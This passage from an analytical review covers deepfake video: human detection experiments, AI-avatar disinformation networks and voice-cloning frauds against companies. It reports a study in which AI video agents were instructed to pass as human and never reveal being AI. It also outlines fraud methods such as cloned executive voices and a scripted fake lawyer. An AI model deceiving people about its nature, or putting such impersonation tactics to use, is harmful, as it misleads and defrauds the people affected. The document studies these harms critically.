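| The movement fits the sound | 3.07 | 2.88 | 4.35 |
| Overall quality is good and it looks real | 3.42 | 3.28 | 4.38 |

By 2020, the picture quality was already close to that of the real clip, at least for one well-lit person in a studio, but the motion was rated 1.59 points lower. These ratings are opinions about quality, and a viewer can give a video 4 out of 5 while knowing that it is fake. The comparison also uses only one real clip.

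The synthetic voice lowered every rating, including the one for how clear the face looked. Liao and colleagues explain that their network produced worse movement from synthetic speech and that the speech sounded fake, which probably made people more critical of the picture.

In a separate comparison, 248 raters gave Everybody Dance Now 3.68 for how well the movement fitted the sound, and Speech2Video 3.38. Since Everybody Dance Now doesn't use sound, raters seem to have rewarded lively movement, as they often do in tests of gestures.

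### Five seconds without sound

In September 2026, Shykula and colleagues published a test that asked viewers whether a clip was real or fake. Their benchmark, DF26, contains 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. Google's Gemini model described each real clip from four of its frames, and seven video generators made matching scenes from the description. Three of the generators, all open models, also made versions that start from the real clip's first frame. In total, the generators produced 2,420 clips.

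Every clip lasts five seconds and has no sound. Shykula and colleagues rejected real clips with any visible text, so viewers couldn't rely on a channel's logo or a garbled caption.

The viewers were volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. In each session, one viewer judged 30 clips. Half were fake, but the viewer did not know the proportion. A third of the clips came from DF26 and the rest from CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, two collections made largely with older methods such as face swaps and lip dubbing. Viewers could replay each clip up to ten times. Shykula and colleagues recorded 232 sessions but not who took part. They estimate from the timing of the sessions that 118 different people did.

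| Collection | Fakes caught | Real clips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% |

Viewers recognised real clips about equally well in all three collections, so the real clips in DF26 were not unusually confusing. The newer fakes were harder to spot, and seeing them next to cruder ones may have made them look even more convincing.

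### Why 52.6% is better than guessing

Shykula and colleagues call 52.6% barely above chance, and the title of their paper includes the claim "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". This goes too far, because 50% is the wrong comparison for fakes alone. Let h be the share of fakes that viewers catch and f the share of real clips that they wrongly call fake. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

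balanced accuracy = ½ × (h + (1 − f)) = ½ × (52.6% + 76.0%) = 64.3%

Someone who guesses without looking will call the same share of real and fake clips fake, so h equals f and balanced accuracy is 50%, however often they guess "fake". DF26's viewers called 24.0% of the real clips fake. Someone guessing "fake" at the same rate would have caught 24.0% of the fakes, but the viewers caught more than twice that share.

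The counts published for the individual generators add up to 588 correct answers out of 1,151, or 51.1%, slightly lower than the headline figure. That would make balanced accuracy 63.5%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

An accuracy of 64% is of little practical use when fakes are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 clips are fake. Viewers with DF26's success rates would catch about 53 of them but would also call 2,376 real clips fake, so about 98% of the clips they called fake would be real. People are less suspicious in ordinary life than in an experiment about fakes, so they would probably call fewer real clips fake and miss more fake ones.

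### Large differences between generators

The results varied widely between generators, which the average doesn't show. The table gives the share of clips that viewers called fake. That answer was correct in every row except the last, which covers real clips.

| Source | Made from | Answers | Called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Text | 132 | 76.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | Text | 125 | 75.2% |
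| Kling 3.0 | Text | 118 | 58.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 117 | 52.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | Text | 118 | 47.5% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | First frame | 113 | 46.0% |
| LTX 2.3 | Text | 97 | 45.4% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Text | 96 | 42.7% |
| Wan 2.2 | First frame | 128 | 33.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | First frame | 107 | 25.2% |
| Real clips | – | 1,150 | 24.0% |

Viewers said the LTX 2.3 clips that start from a real frame were fake in 25.2% of 107 answers, about as often as they said this of real clips. With so few answers, the margin of error is about eight points, so there could still be a small difference. But for these clips, the claim that people can't tell fake from real holds up quite well. Software detectors flagged them more easily than most of the other generated clips, so they do contain traces of generation that people miss.

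The real first frame gives the model a real face, jacket and room to start from, and in five seconds it has little time to drift from them. Systems that animate a photograph have the same advantage. Two of the live systems described earlier, Avatar-Forever and Vorch-Streamer, are also built on LTX 2.3. However, the lips in a DF26 clip only need to look as though they are saying something, while an audio-driven presenter's lips have to match the words the viewer hears.

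A generator's popularity poorly predicted how often its clips would deceive people. Of the seven generators, Grok Imagine had the highest rating on a leaderboard by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which asks people which of two videos they prefer. HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest rating, yet viewers recognized its clips as fake much less often than Grok Imagine's. A striking, polished video may win a comparison and still look less like ordinary footage of someone talking.

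Overall, viewers identified as fake 65% of the clips from the four commercial generators and 41% of those from the three open ones. Part of the difference may be due to different scenes, because the commercial platforms' rules kept Shykula and colleagues from using those platforms to generate official statements.

The order changes with other subjects. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), every clip started from a real frame of a war, disaster or other crisis. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from open models and 52.9% of those from commercial ones. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) showed 87 people silent clips of films, historical scenes and nature. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips made from an image and 43% of those made from text, which reverses DF26's pattern. But the text clips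 came from Veo 3 and the image clips from an LTX model, so the difference could come from the models rather than the method. Neither study tested presenters, and neither the type of company nor the use of a real image seems to predict reliably whether people will notice that a clip is synthetic.

### Ten minutes with a live avatar

In June 2026, Barrington and colleagues reported a very different result in their DeepSpeak-Agentic study. They recruited 200 people for a video call of at least ten minutes without telling them they would be talking to an AI agent. Each agent combined a language model, a synthetic voice and one of eight stock avatars from Tavus and HeyGen. It held a casual chat, interviewed the participant for a teaching job, planned a birthday party or made up a story. Its instructions were to pass as human and never mention being an AI.

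After the call, participants reported how long they had taken to realise that they were talking to an AI:

| Time to realise | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 80.5% |
| 10 to 30 seconds | 13.0% |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 2.0% |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 0.5% |
| Over 5 minutes | 3.0% |
| Never | 1.0% |

They also described in their own words what had given the agent away, and Barrington and colleagues sorted the descriptions into categories with the help of a language model. The most common cues were:

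- unnatural movement (18.0%)
- the tone and pattern of the voice (16.1%)
- facial expressions (11.3%)
- an appearance that was too perfect (11.1%)
- a mouth out of step with the speech (9.5%)
- slow responses (6.6%)
- a bobbing head (6.6%)

Even so, the most common rating for the picture, the voice and the conversation was "quite realistic". People can find an avatar realistic and still know that it isn't a person, which is another reason to keep quality ratings separate from deception tests.

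The reported times are less reliable than they look. Barrington and colleagues told participants that they had been talking to an AI before asking when they had realised it. Someone who had vaguely felt that something was wrong might remember this as certainty, and few people like to admit that they were fooled for ten minutes. One participant who chose "over 5 minutes" also wrote that the cues had been there from the beginning.

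The study also had no calls with a human representative, so nobody knows how many people, if any, would have suspected a real stranger who was stiff and had a poor connection. The 80.5% can at best be compared with DF26's 52.6%. The study has no figure to compare with the 76.0% for real clips, so balanced accuracy can't be calculated.

### Why the two results differ so much

Sound probably explains much of the difference. DF26 viewers could not hear a flat voice or notice lips that missed a consonant. Those two kinds of cue make up about a quarter of the cues that participants in the live study named.

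The length of the calls matters less than it seems to. Ten minutes give an avatar many chances to make a mistake, but most participants said they needed less than ten seconds. DF26's viewers could have watched a clip for 50 seconds by replaying it, but their median answer time was 6.5 seconds when they were right and 8.7 seconds when they were wrong.

In a conversation, the avatar also has to react to the other person. A smile that would look fine in a recorded speech looks odd when that person has just said something sad. One participant noticed that the agent kept mirroring their phrasing.

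The agents took 3.79 seconds on average to start a reply, and in one case more than 36 seconds. The usual gap in conversations between English speakers is about a quarter of a second. Such delays would make many people suspicious, but they can hardly explain most of the judgments made within ten seconds. The agents spoke first, with a greeting that would often have lasted longer than that, so many participants hadn't yet waited for a reply. If they remember correctly, they based their judgments on the movement, face and voice, and the delay only confirmed them.

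The studies also used different generators and different kinds of participants, so none of these explanations is certain. A simple test would be to cut silent five-second clips from the recorded calls, which Barrington and colleagues have released to researchers, and show them to new viewers along with clips of the human participants. If the new viewers did as badly as viewers did on DF26, the sound and the conversation would be the main reasons for the difference. If they still recognised most of the avatars, the main reason would be the picture.

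### Short clips with sound

DF26's clips are silent and were not generated from audio, and the live study tested conversation. *BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026) comes closer to testing a recorded presenter. The researchers filmed 496 consenting people with their own webcams in five languages and used the recordings to make fakes with 11 video methods. Then 51 fluent speakers of the languages rated about a thousand clips, played with sound, as real, probably real, probably fake or fake.

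Viewers accepted 87.6% of the real clips as real or probably real. They accepted 47.5% of the clips from AvatarForcing, which animates a photograph from a recording. Counting the other 52.5% as detected gives a balanced accuracy of about 70%, somewhat better than on DF26. Only 26.4% of the clips from UniAVGen, another audio-driven method, passed as real. The choice of generator therefore affects viewers' judgments at least as much with sound as without it.

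Segna and colleagues also compared real voices with cloned ones:

| Method | Passed as real, with a real voice | Passed as real, with a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| LatentSync (lip dubbing) | 66.7% | 26.9% |
| KeySync (lip dubbing) | 63.3% | 38.1% |
| AvatarForcing (photograph) | 43.5% | 48.3% |

The cloned voice made the lip-dubbed clips much less convincing. The voice belonged to another participant, so part of the effect may come from the voice not suiting the face. The AvatarForcing clips showed no such effect, perhaps because raters were already judging a whole generated face instead of real footage with a new mouth. Only 23 to 30 clips of each method had a real voice, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

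People often misjudge whether a video is real even when it has sound. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged clips with sound from two older deepfake collections. They got 63.3% right in one collection and 59.5% in the other. After each answer, the software showed them whether the clip was real. When they later judged the same clips in a new order, they still got only about 68% right. Their confidence was about 12 points higher than their accuracy.

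In another study, *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), 31 hearing participants did much better, getting 88.0% right. The 49 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, some of whom used cochlear implants, scored lower, at 76.4%, mainly because they more often mistook real clips for fakes. This suggests that hearing the speech helps people recognize real video as well as catch fakes.

Viewers may soon be unable to recognise a fake video by its voice. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged audio-only recordings. They recognised real speech less reliably than most kinds of synthetic speech, because they had become suspicious of real recordings too. Speech from commercial voice services was among the hardest to identify. An avatar with such a voice would lack one of the flaws that participants in the live study noticed most.

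None of these tests covers a recorded, audio-driven presenter who speaks for several minutes, as in a lecture or a news bulletin. Most BabelFake clips last between 5 and 15 seconds, too short for viewers to notice a gesture that repeats every half minute or a face that slowly changes. But unlike someone in a live call, a recorded presenter doesn't have to answer anyone, and the producer can replace the worst passages before publishing the video. Viewers might therefore detect a synthetic presenter more easily in a long recording than in a short clip, but less easily than in a live call, though this is an untested guess.

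## Invented presenters in disinformation

Outside such tests, viewers rarely look for fakes, and an invented presenter gives them little to check. They can't compare the face with earlier appearances, and no politician or celebrity comes forward to deny saying the words. The publisher only has to make a stranger pass for a journalist or an expert, which is much easier with a desk, a logo and a confident voice. In GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*, Karen Allen, a former reporter who now researches AI, warns that people with malicious intent are using journalists' credibility to push their own narratives.

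Invented presenters are also cheap, because a propagandist or a seller of clicks can publish every day in several languages without hiring anyone. In *AI-generated misinformation targets Singapore* (NUS School of Computing, 2026), Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, describes an automated pipeline in which a language model writes the script and other software makes and edits the voice and video. Languages that moderators watch less closely are especially attractive. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, moderators watch English-language content there much more closely than content in the country's other official languages.

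Synthetic newsreaders began as an open experiment, and covert use followed a few years later. In 2018, China's state news agency, Xinhua, introduced a stilted AI anchor that DW recalls as more of a curiosity than a threat.

### Wolf News

In February 2023, Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* described two videos from Wolf News, an outlet that probably never existed. Graphika, a company that maps online communities and investigates covert campaigns, had found the videos in late 2022 while tracking Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese spam operation active on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. One video accused the US government of hypocrisy over gun violence, and the other praised cooperation between China and the United States. Graphika had never before seen a state-aligned operation use video of invented people.

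The analysts first took the two newsreaders for hired actors, because an unrelated operation in Pakistan had paid commercial script readers to narrate fake news reports. They then found the same faces in ordinary advertising through a reverse image search. In a video for freight brokers, the male newsreader introduced himself as Mr. Cruise and said he was an avatar. Both faces were listed as Anna and Jason in the public catalogue of Synthesia, whose subscriptions started at $30 a month.

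The videos' English scripts were full of grammatical errors, and Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes* mentions monotonous voices, stilted expressions, delayed sound and eyes that blinked too slowly. The operation used fake accounts to spread the videos, and no video Graphika found had more than 300 views. Graphika thought the technology mainly helped the operators make videos quickly and cheaply. Within weeks, other unidentified people had used the same tools to make videos aimed at online discussions in Burkina Faso.

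Synthesia's rules already banned political content, and the company said it screened everything before release. It later banned the customers responsible. Popular Science also reports that Synthesia modelled its stock avatars on real actors, so even an invented presenter may have the face of a real actor with good reason to object to the video.

### Thirty TikTok accounts about Singapore and Malaysia

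By 2026, networks of invented presenters were reaching many more people. For *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (July 13, 2026), the Singapore news broadcaster CNA (formerly Channel NewsAsia) examined 30 accounts that posted more than 550 videos between October 2025 and June 2026. About 500 of the videos, or nearly nine in ten, made false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia. Those videos had more than 3 million views in total.

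Many of the videos started from real news, such as one that used the closure of an ExxonMobil plant as proof of Singapore's decline. Others were entirely made up, such as the story that the country's foreign minister had begged China and Indonesia not to open a shipping route that bypassed Singapore's port. The videos presented Singapore's fortunes as dependent on China, while several about Malaysia blamed its development problems on policies that sidelined ethnic Chinese citizens.

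CNA's widely repeated 98% figure covers videos with AI-generated, manipulated or copied female personas. The News International's *98% of fake TikTok news anchors are AI, study finds* (2026) wrongly gives it as the share of presenters who were AI-generated. Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026) also uses a broader category, referring to videos that were "AI-generated or altered". Some of the women may therefore be real people whose pictures the producers used, and the 98% figure doesn't separate them from the invented ones.

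The investigation also doesn't establish how the producers made the videos. The News International reports that half of the accounts used the same audio tracks, that the lips were distorted and that the heads hardly moved. Audio-driven software could produce this, since it can animate any number of faces from one recording. Lip dubbing over copied footage would produce much the same result. General-purpose video generators are another possibility, and DW reports that people with no media training have used tools such as Google's Veo to make broadcast-style videos for a few hundred euros.

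Thairath Online doesn't name an operator, but it reports that the accounts shared scripts, voices and faces and posted at similar times, so a single producer may be behind them. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University, told CNA that the goal appeared to be to erode trust and divide society. That is a reasonable inference from the content, but it doesn't identify who paid for the videos. After CNA contacted TikTok about the network, TikTok shut down two sample accounts under its rules on deceptive behaviour. Those rules cover spam and fake reviews as well as influence operations, so the closures don't establish the motive.

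### German experts who don't exist

In July 2026, Lea Frühwirth of CeMAS, a German research centre that studies disinformation and extremism, identified 47 YouTube channels on which AI-generated speakers discussed politics. *This Expert Does Not Exist* (Frühwirth, 2026) analyses 38 of them. According to *Diese Expert:innen gibt es nicht* (Wannenmacher, 2026), these 38 channels published 1,876 videos between December 2025 and August 7, 2026, and had about 7.55 million views, 66,168 subscribers and 29,399 comments. Euronews' *AI-generated 'experts' make up large network of German political videos* (2026) mentions the views alongside all 47 channels, but the count covers only these 38.

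Most of the videos dealt with geopolitics, including the wars in Iran and Ukraine. German domestic politics came up in 795 videos, or 42%. The speakers kept returning to a supposedly unstoppable crisis in Germany, the failure of the federal government and the rise of the AfD, a far-right party. Some videos contained no provably false statement. A viewer who checked each fact might find nothing wrong and still wrongly believe that dozens of independent experts had reached the same conclusion.

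The channels were probably connected. Frühwirth found overlapping avatars, similar registration dates, shared topics and the same design mistakes. One channel's operators had published a making-of video, which showed software menus in Cyrillic and a keyboard with Latin and Cyrillic letters. This suggests that some of the people involved spoke Russian, but it does not link them to the Russian state or any particular organisation. Frühwirth leaves open who ran and financed the channels, and whether the operators wanted money, political influence or both.

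The speakers fit Frühwirth's definition of AI avatars, which covers speakers generated entirely with AI. That makes lip dubbing of real footage unlikely, but the software could have worked from a recording or a typed description.

Her search began with channels about China and geopolitics, so it could easily have missed networks that cover other subjects. She also left out YouTube's short videos and other platforms. Her finding that 93% of the videos were on political or geopolitical topics therefore applies to this network and can't be generalized to all synthetic presenters.

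### Politics as a way to make money

Some of the channels with the largest audiences look more like businesses than campaigns. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), a report by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, describes more than two dozen channels that imitate news reports and have close to two million subscribers between them. DFRLab, part of an American think tank, found synthetic hosts, automated narration, duplicated material and synchronised posting. The channels occasionally mixed invented events into their commentary. One of them, Expert News, reported destruction that never happened. DFRLab's title describes the operation as view farming, which suggests a commercial motive, but high view counts would suit a propagandist just as well.

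In an older case on Chinese social media, AI-generated Russian women praised ties between China and Russia and then sold snacks, drinks and nutritional supplements. Wei-Ping Li, a fellow at the Taiwan FactCheck Center, told VOA that she thought the makers were more interested in selling products than in running a state campaign. RSIS describes a slower scheme, in which the creators first build a loyal audience and later use it for financial scams, so a channel that carries no advertising and sells nothing could still have a commercial purpose.

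Human actors can also play invented presenters. Semafor's *Paid actors, AI writing* traced two seemingly unconnected American political commentators, "William" and "Omar", and found that they were actors reading formulaic scripts, apparently written by or with language models. Two videos that Semafor mentions had about 250,000 views each. Avatars would have saved the cost of hiring actors, but the actors evidently drew enough viewers to be worth it.

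Invented experts can also keep an audience when the platform labels their videos as AI-generated. Graphika's *Pundit by Prompt* covers more than 300 accounts and other assets, mainly in English and Spanish, that feature recurring AI personas or deepfakes of public figures posing as experts. Most of the YouTube videos had an AI label, yet some viewers still left comments and questions. These viewers may have missed the label, or seen it and not minded.

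### Output, views and people

The investigations counted videos and views but did not measure the videos' effect on opinion. The averages below come from dividing the published totals.

| Network | Videos | Views | Average per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf News | 2 | Under 300 each | Under 300 |
| Singapore and Malaysia (TikTok) | About 500 false or misleading | More than 3 million | About 6,000 |
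| German-language experts (YouTube) | 1,876 | 7.55 million | About 4,000 |
| War coverage (YouTube) | – | Nearly 2 billion | – |

The two middle networks produced surprisingly few videos. The 30 TikTok accounts posted about two a day between them, and the average German channel posted about six a month. One person with a camera could easily match the output of one of these channels. The advantage of synthetic presenters is that a small team can run dozens of channels, each with a different face.

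View counts can also overstate the number of people reached, because one person can watch several videos. If each viewer of the German channels had watched ten videos (a hypothetical figure), the 7.55 million views would have come from 755,000 people. Some of them would have lived in Austria or Switzerland, and some would have stopped watching after a few seconds.

The South China Morning Post carried an earlier CNA investigation of nearly 300 AI-generated Chinese-language videos on YouTube, most of them attacking Singapore's prime minister. The videos had millions of views, which experts suggested could have come from bots or other automation. But Frühwirth saw interactions on the German channels that suggested at least some of the users were genuine.

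The war channels have about 1,000 views for every subscriber, while the German ones have 114. Much of the war channels' audience probably found the videos through recommendations or searches rather than returning for a particular host. Automated traffic would also raise the ratio, and only YouTube has the data to tell these explanations apart.

### Does fabricated video persuade more than text?

In an experiment reported in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) invented scandals about the American senator Elizabeth Warren and presented them to different groups as fabricated video, audio or text. Nearly half of the people who saw the video believed that the scandal had happened, but the audio and text versions were about as convincing.

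Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) ran a larger comparison for *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*. They used 72 existing political clips and 7,609 American participants, who received each message as a video, as a detailed transcript, or not at all. People were more likely to believe that something had happened when they saw it on video, but their attitudes and intentions changed much less. The difference in attitudes between video and text was about the same as the difference between text and no message, or smaller.

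A smaller study, *Seeing Is Believing* (Sundar, Molina and Cho, 2021), gave false stories to 180 WhatsApp users in India as text, audio or video, and found that the users considered the video version more credible. The stories, country and app differed from those in the American studies, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Together, the three experiments provide some evidence that video makes a false event easier to believe, though the Warren study found no such advantage. They provide much less evidence that video changes political opinions more than text does.

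None of the three experiments tested invented presenters, which may have a smaller effect because they describe events instead of showing them. A clip of a politician taking a bribe seems to be evidence of the bribe, whereas a newsreader who reports it is only making a claim, as a written article would. In the TikTok story about the shipping route, the video shows a woman talking while the supposed begging takes place off camera, so it lacks much of what makes video convincing.

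Networks of presenters may instead work by repetition, which these experiments didn't test either. Saifuddin told CNA that hearing a claim repeatedly from different accounts makes it familiar and therefore plausible, even if no single video convinces anyone. The German channels repeat the same opinions through many faces, which also makes experts appear to agree. This could plausibly work better than one very realistic presenter. Saifuddin also warned that view counts measure reach and can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

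### Cheap production or limited reach

Cheap production probably changes the scale of the problem. In 2022, a state-aligned operation got fewer than 300 views for each of its avatar videos. Less than four years later, networks with no known state support have millions of views. AI content farms are also multiplying. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 3,006 of them in March 2026, up 44% in five months, according to The News International. Moderators have to investigate each network, while its operators can open new channels with new faces in an afternoon. The 47 German-language channels lasted for months, although Frühwirth calls their coordination obvious.

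GIJN's article warns that fabricated news may make people less willing to believe real investigative reporters. If so, a network could damage journalism even when every viewer recognises its presenters as fake.

One argument that synthetic presenters have a limited effect is that false claims were already easy to produce. Text costs almost nothing, and the Pakistani script readers and Semafor's actors show that a human presenter is affordable too. Attention is much scarcer. Doubling the number of videos doesn't give people more time to watch them, and the platforms' recommendation systems still determine which ones most users see.

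Existing beliefs limit the effect further. In NUS School of Computing's *Fabricating Political Upheaval in Singapore*, Tung argues that fabricated videos about Singapore's politics appeal particularly to people who already lean against the establishment, and that most of the country's well-educated citizens can judge implausible claims for themselves. This is his expert opinion, and he doesn't report a test of it. The German network fits this pattern, since viewers who seek out videos about the government's failure probably didn't support the government before. But a video that only hardens existing views could still matter in a close election by making the people who hold them more likely to vote.

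On the evidence so far, limited reach explains more of what happened in these cases. The TikTok and German videos averaged a few thousand views each, and the experiments found that video persuades only slightly better than text, if at all. The main reason for doubt is the war channels, which drew nearly two billion views. Even a very small effect per view could add up at that scale, and nobody has measured that effect.

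It would help first if YouTube and TikTok released the number of different people who watched each network, how long they watched, where they lived and how they found the videos. If ten times as many videos reached nearly ten times as many people, the low cost of production would be the bigger problem. If a handful of videos drew most of the viewers however many the operators uploaded, efforts to limit the damage should focus on how the platforms recommend videos.

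Researchers also need to test the presenters themselves. They could give the same false script to separate groups as text, as audio, from a human actor and from an invented newsreader. Two more groups would hear it eight times, one from the same face and the other from eight different faces. If the eight faces persuaded people noticeably better than one, the apparent agreement between experts would be a greater danger than improvements in how any single avatar looks. The researchers should question the groups again after a few weeks, because a belief that fades within days has little political value.

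Such tests have to be large. Suppose that half of the people in a comparison group hold some belief and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one percentage point, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 39,200

Detecting a rise of five points would take about 1,570 people in each group. Most ordinary surveys would be too small to detect a one-point effect, which could still decide a close election. A platform could run a large enough test much more easily, by removing one of these networks from the recommendations of a random half of its users and then surveying both halves.

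## Impersonating real people

Impersonation videos exploit the trust viewers already have in the person on screen, whom they know or whose position they at least respect. An invented newsreader has to build that trust first, so impersonation can do things an invented presenter can't, such as persuade an accountant to follow an order that appears to come from the chief executive.

### What an impersonation now needs

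An impersonation generally needs a likeness and a voice. One photograph can supply the likeness, and voice-cloning software can imitate the voice from a recording of the person speaking. The person doesn't have to know about the photograph or the recording.

LumièreNet, a 2019 method, was much harder to abuse than later systems that work from a single photograph. It relied on hours of studio footage of an instructor who had agreed to take part. Hardly anyone apart from a few figures such as Barack Obama has published that much uniform footage, so in practice the method required the person's cooperation.

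Public speakers are still the most exposed to impersonation. Politicians, executives, lecturers and influencers publish hours of video in which they face the camera and talk clearly. This footage includes clean samples of their voices and shows details that a photograph may leave out. An impersonator may not need to generate a whole presenter, because lip dubbing can put new words into existing footage. Impersonators also have a reason to target public speakers, because people act on what they say.

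Being well known offers some protection too. Followers know how a politician talks, reporters can call the politician's office, and somebody may recognise the original footage. A finance employee who has seen the chief executive only in company videos has much less to compare a fake with.

### Politicians and influencers

In August 2026, NewsGuard reported that pro-Kremlin Telegram channels were spreading fake videos of two Ukrainian lawmakers appearing to call for surrender and peace talks. gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) reports that the videos had about 130,000 views in two weeks and suggests that they were meant to weaken Ukrainian support for the war. What the lawmakers appear to say fits that purpose, but people who follow pro-Kremlin channels probably agree with much of the message already, and the view count doesn't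 show how many other Ukrainians saw it.

The picture probably adds more here than it does with an invented newsreader, because these videos appear to show the person making the appeal. Nobody has measured how much difference the picture made.

A fake that poses as a leaked recording is harder to deny convincingly, because people who really had the conversation would deny it too. Ukrinform's *Deepfake from Turkey* describes a video in which Ukraine's top commander and the head of the presidential office appear to discuss kickbacks to an American senator. Russian media and Telegram channels spread the video, which supposedly came from a Turkish outlet.

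*AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation* (Serapio, 2026) describes a much larger operation. Researchers at McGill University found at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used deepfakes to spread divisive political content. Over three months, about 3,000 of their videos had more than 20 million views. The operators took footage of real influencers, added AI-generated voices and altered the picture to fit the new words, which is closer to lip dubbing than to full presenter generation.

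One of the influencers was Cole Bennett, who comments on politics in Alberta and the United States. In October 2026, while he was posting about Alberta's referendum, followers sent him videos in which a fake version of him said things he had never said. Other videos dealt with elections in British Columbia and Quebec and with the US midterms. The researchers could not identify the operators or their motive, but they think the network is based outside North America, possibly in east or south Asia.

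The average is about 6,700 views per video, close to the roughly 6,000 for the TikTok videos about Singapore and Malaysia. The comparison is rough because the countries and topics differ, but it doesn't suggest that impersonating a real person attracts a larger audience than using an invented presenter. It also doesn't show how common such videos are overall. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) note in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* that there is little evidence about how political deepfakes circulate during major events in democracies.

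### Fraud against companies

Criminals who impersonate executives need to convince only one or two people. These are four of the best-known frauds since 2024:

| Fraud | Money sent | What the victims saw or heard |
|---|---|---|
| Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | US$25.6 million | A message, then a video call with several fake colleagues |
| Massimo Moratti, Italy, 2025 | Nearly €1 million | The cloned voice of a government minister |
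| Fideuram, Italy, 2026 | €95 million (US$108 million) | A message, then a phone call in a cloned voice |
| Many companies, 2024–2026 (alleged by US prosecutors) | More than US$129 million | Messages, then calls with cloned voices and sometimes faces |

The fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm, began with a message to an employee in Hong Kong. The sender claimed to be the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put the doubts aside and made 15 transfers. Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’* reports that the police said the employee was the only real person on the video calls. The employee discovered the fraud by raising the matter with headquarters, Dezeen reports. All the money had gone by the time the police heard about the fraud on January 29, 2024, according to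 Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

Hong Kong police said soon after the Arup fraud that they believed the criminals had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices. Prerecorded video can deliver orders but can't answer unexpected questions. Many retellings assume instead that the criminals held a live conversation using other people's faces. The police assessment was early and isn't conclusive, but it makes Arup a poor example of live impersonation.

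In the best-documented recent case, prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men on November 5, 2026. No court has convicted any of them on these charges, and Heaton (2026) reports in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* that one man's lawyers deny them.

Prosecutors allege that someone posing as a chief executive would first contact an employee, often in the accounting department, about a confidential deal. The callers used AI to mimic the executive's voice and "sometimes the image" on phone or video calls, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Someone posing as a lawyer from a major firm then told the employee where to send the money.

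Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) lists six victims' losses, ranging from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company and totaling $31.9 million, about a quarter of the alleged total. In their announcement, the prosecutors don't name the software or explain how the imitation worked, so it is unclear how much of the money depended on a fake face.

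*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes a failed attempt from October 2024. A fake executive and a fake lawyer persuaded an employee of a New York investment firm to authorise a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment. Its staff had presumably never spoken to either impostor, so they had less reason to trust the request.

The fraud at Fideuram, Intesa Sanpaolo's private banking arm, followed almost the same plan. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message in February that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. They said a caller with the cloned voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the request, and the chairman had his finance department send the money abroad.

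Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, who recovered about €53 million. About €36 million is still missing, and the published figures don't account for another €6 million or so.

### How much the picture added to the frauds

Fideuram lost about four times as much as Arup in a fraud with no reported use of video. Very large frauds can succeed without video, at least when a message and a voice fit what the victim expects.

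The video may still have been important at Arup, where the first message made the employee suspicious. A phone call in the finance chief's cloned voice might also have worked, but it could not so easily have shown several colleagues seeming to accept the order. As with the German channels full of invented experts, the apparent agreement may have been more persuasive than the realism of any one face.

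The false story probably matters more than the picture or the voice. A supposedly confidential deal explains why the order arrives through an unusual channel and gives the employee a reason not to ask anyone about it. Prosecutors in the American case say one defendant kept a handwritten script called "Lawyer Call", with language meant to stop employees from discussing the deal with colleagues. Heaton, who advises companies on technology, argues that the fake lawyer was more important than the deepfake because a second voice makes the request seem already checked by a professional. The two-part plan at Fideuram supports this view, since the lawyer's call was apparently decisive there too.

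Security companies sometimes make video seem more important than the evidence suggests. *Deepfake Financial Fraud* (2026), from the face recognition vendor CaraComp, uses the €95 million theft to introduce its explanation of how a familiar face on a video call fools people, but Reuters' sources mentioned no video call.

### Endorsements that nobody gave

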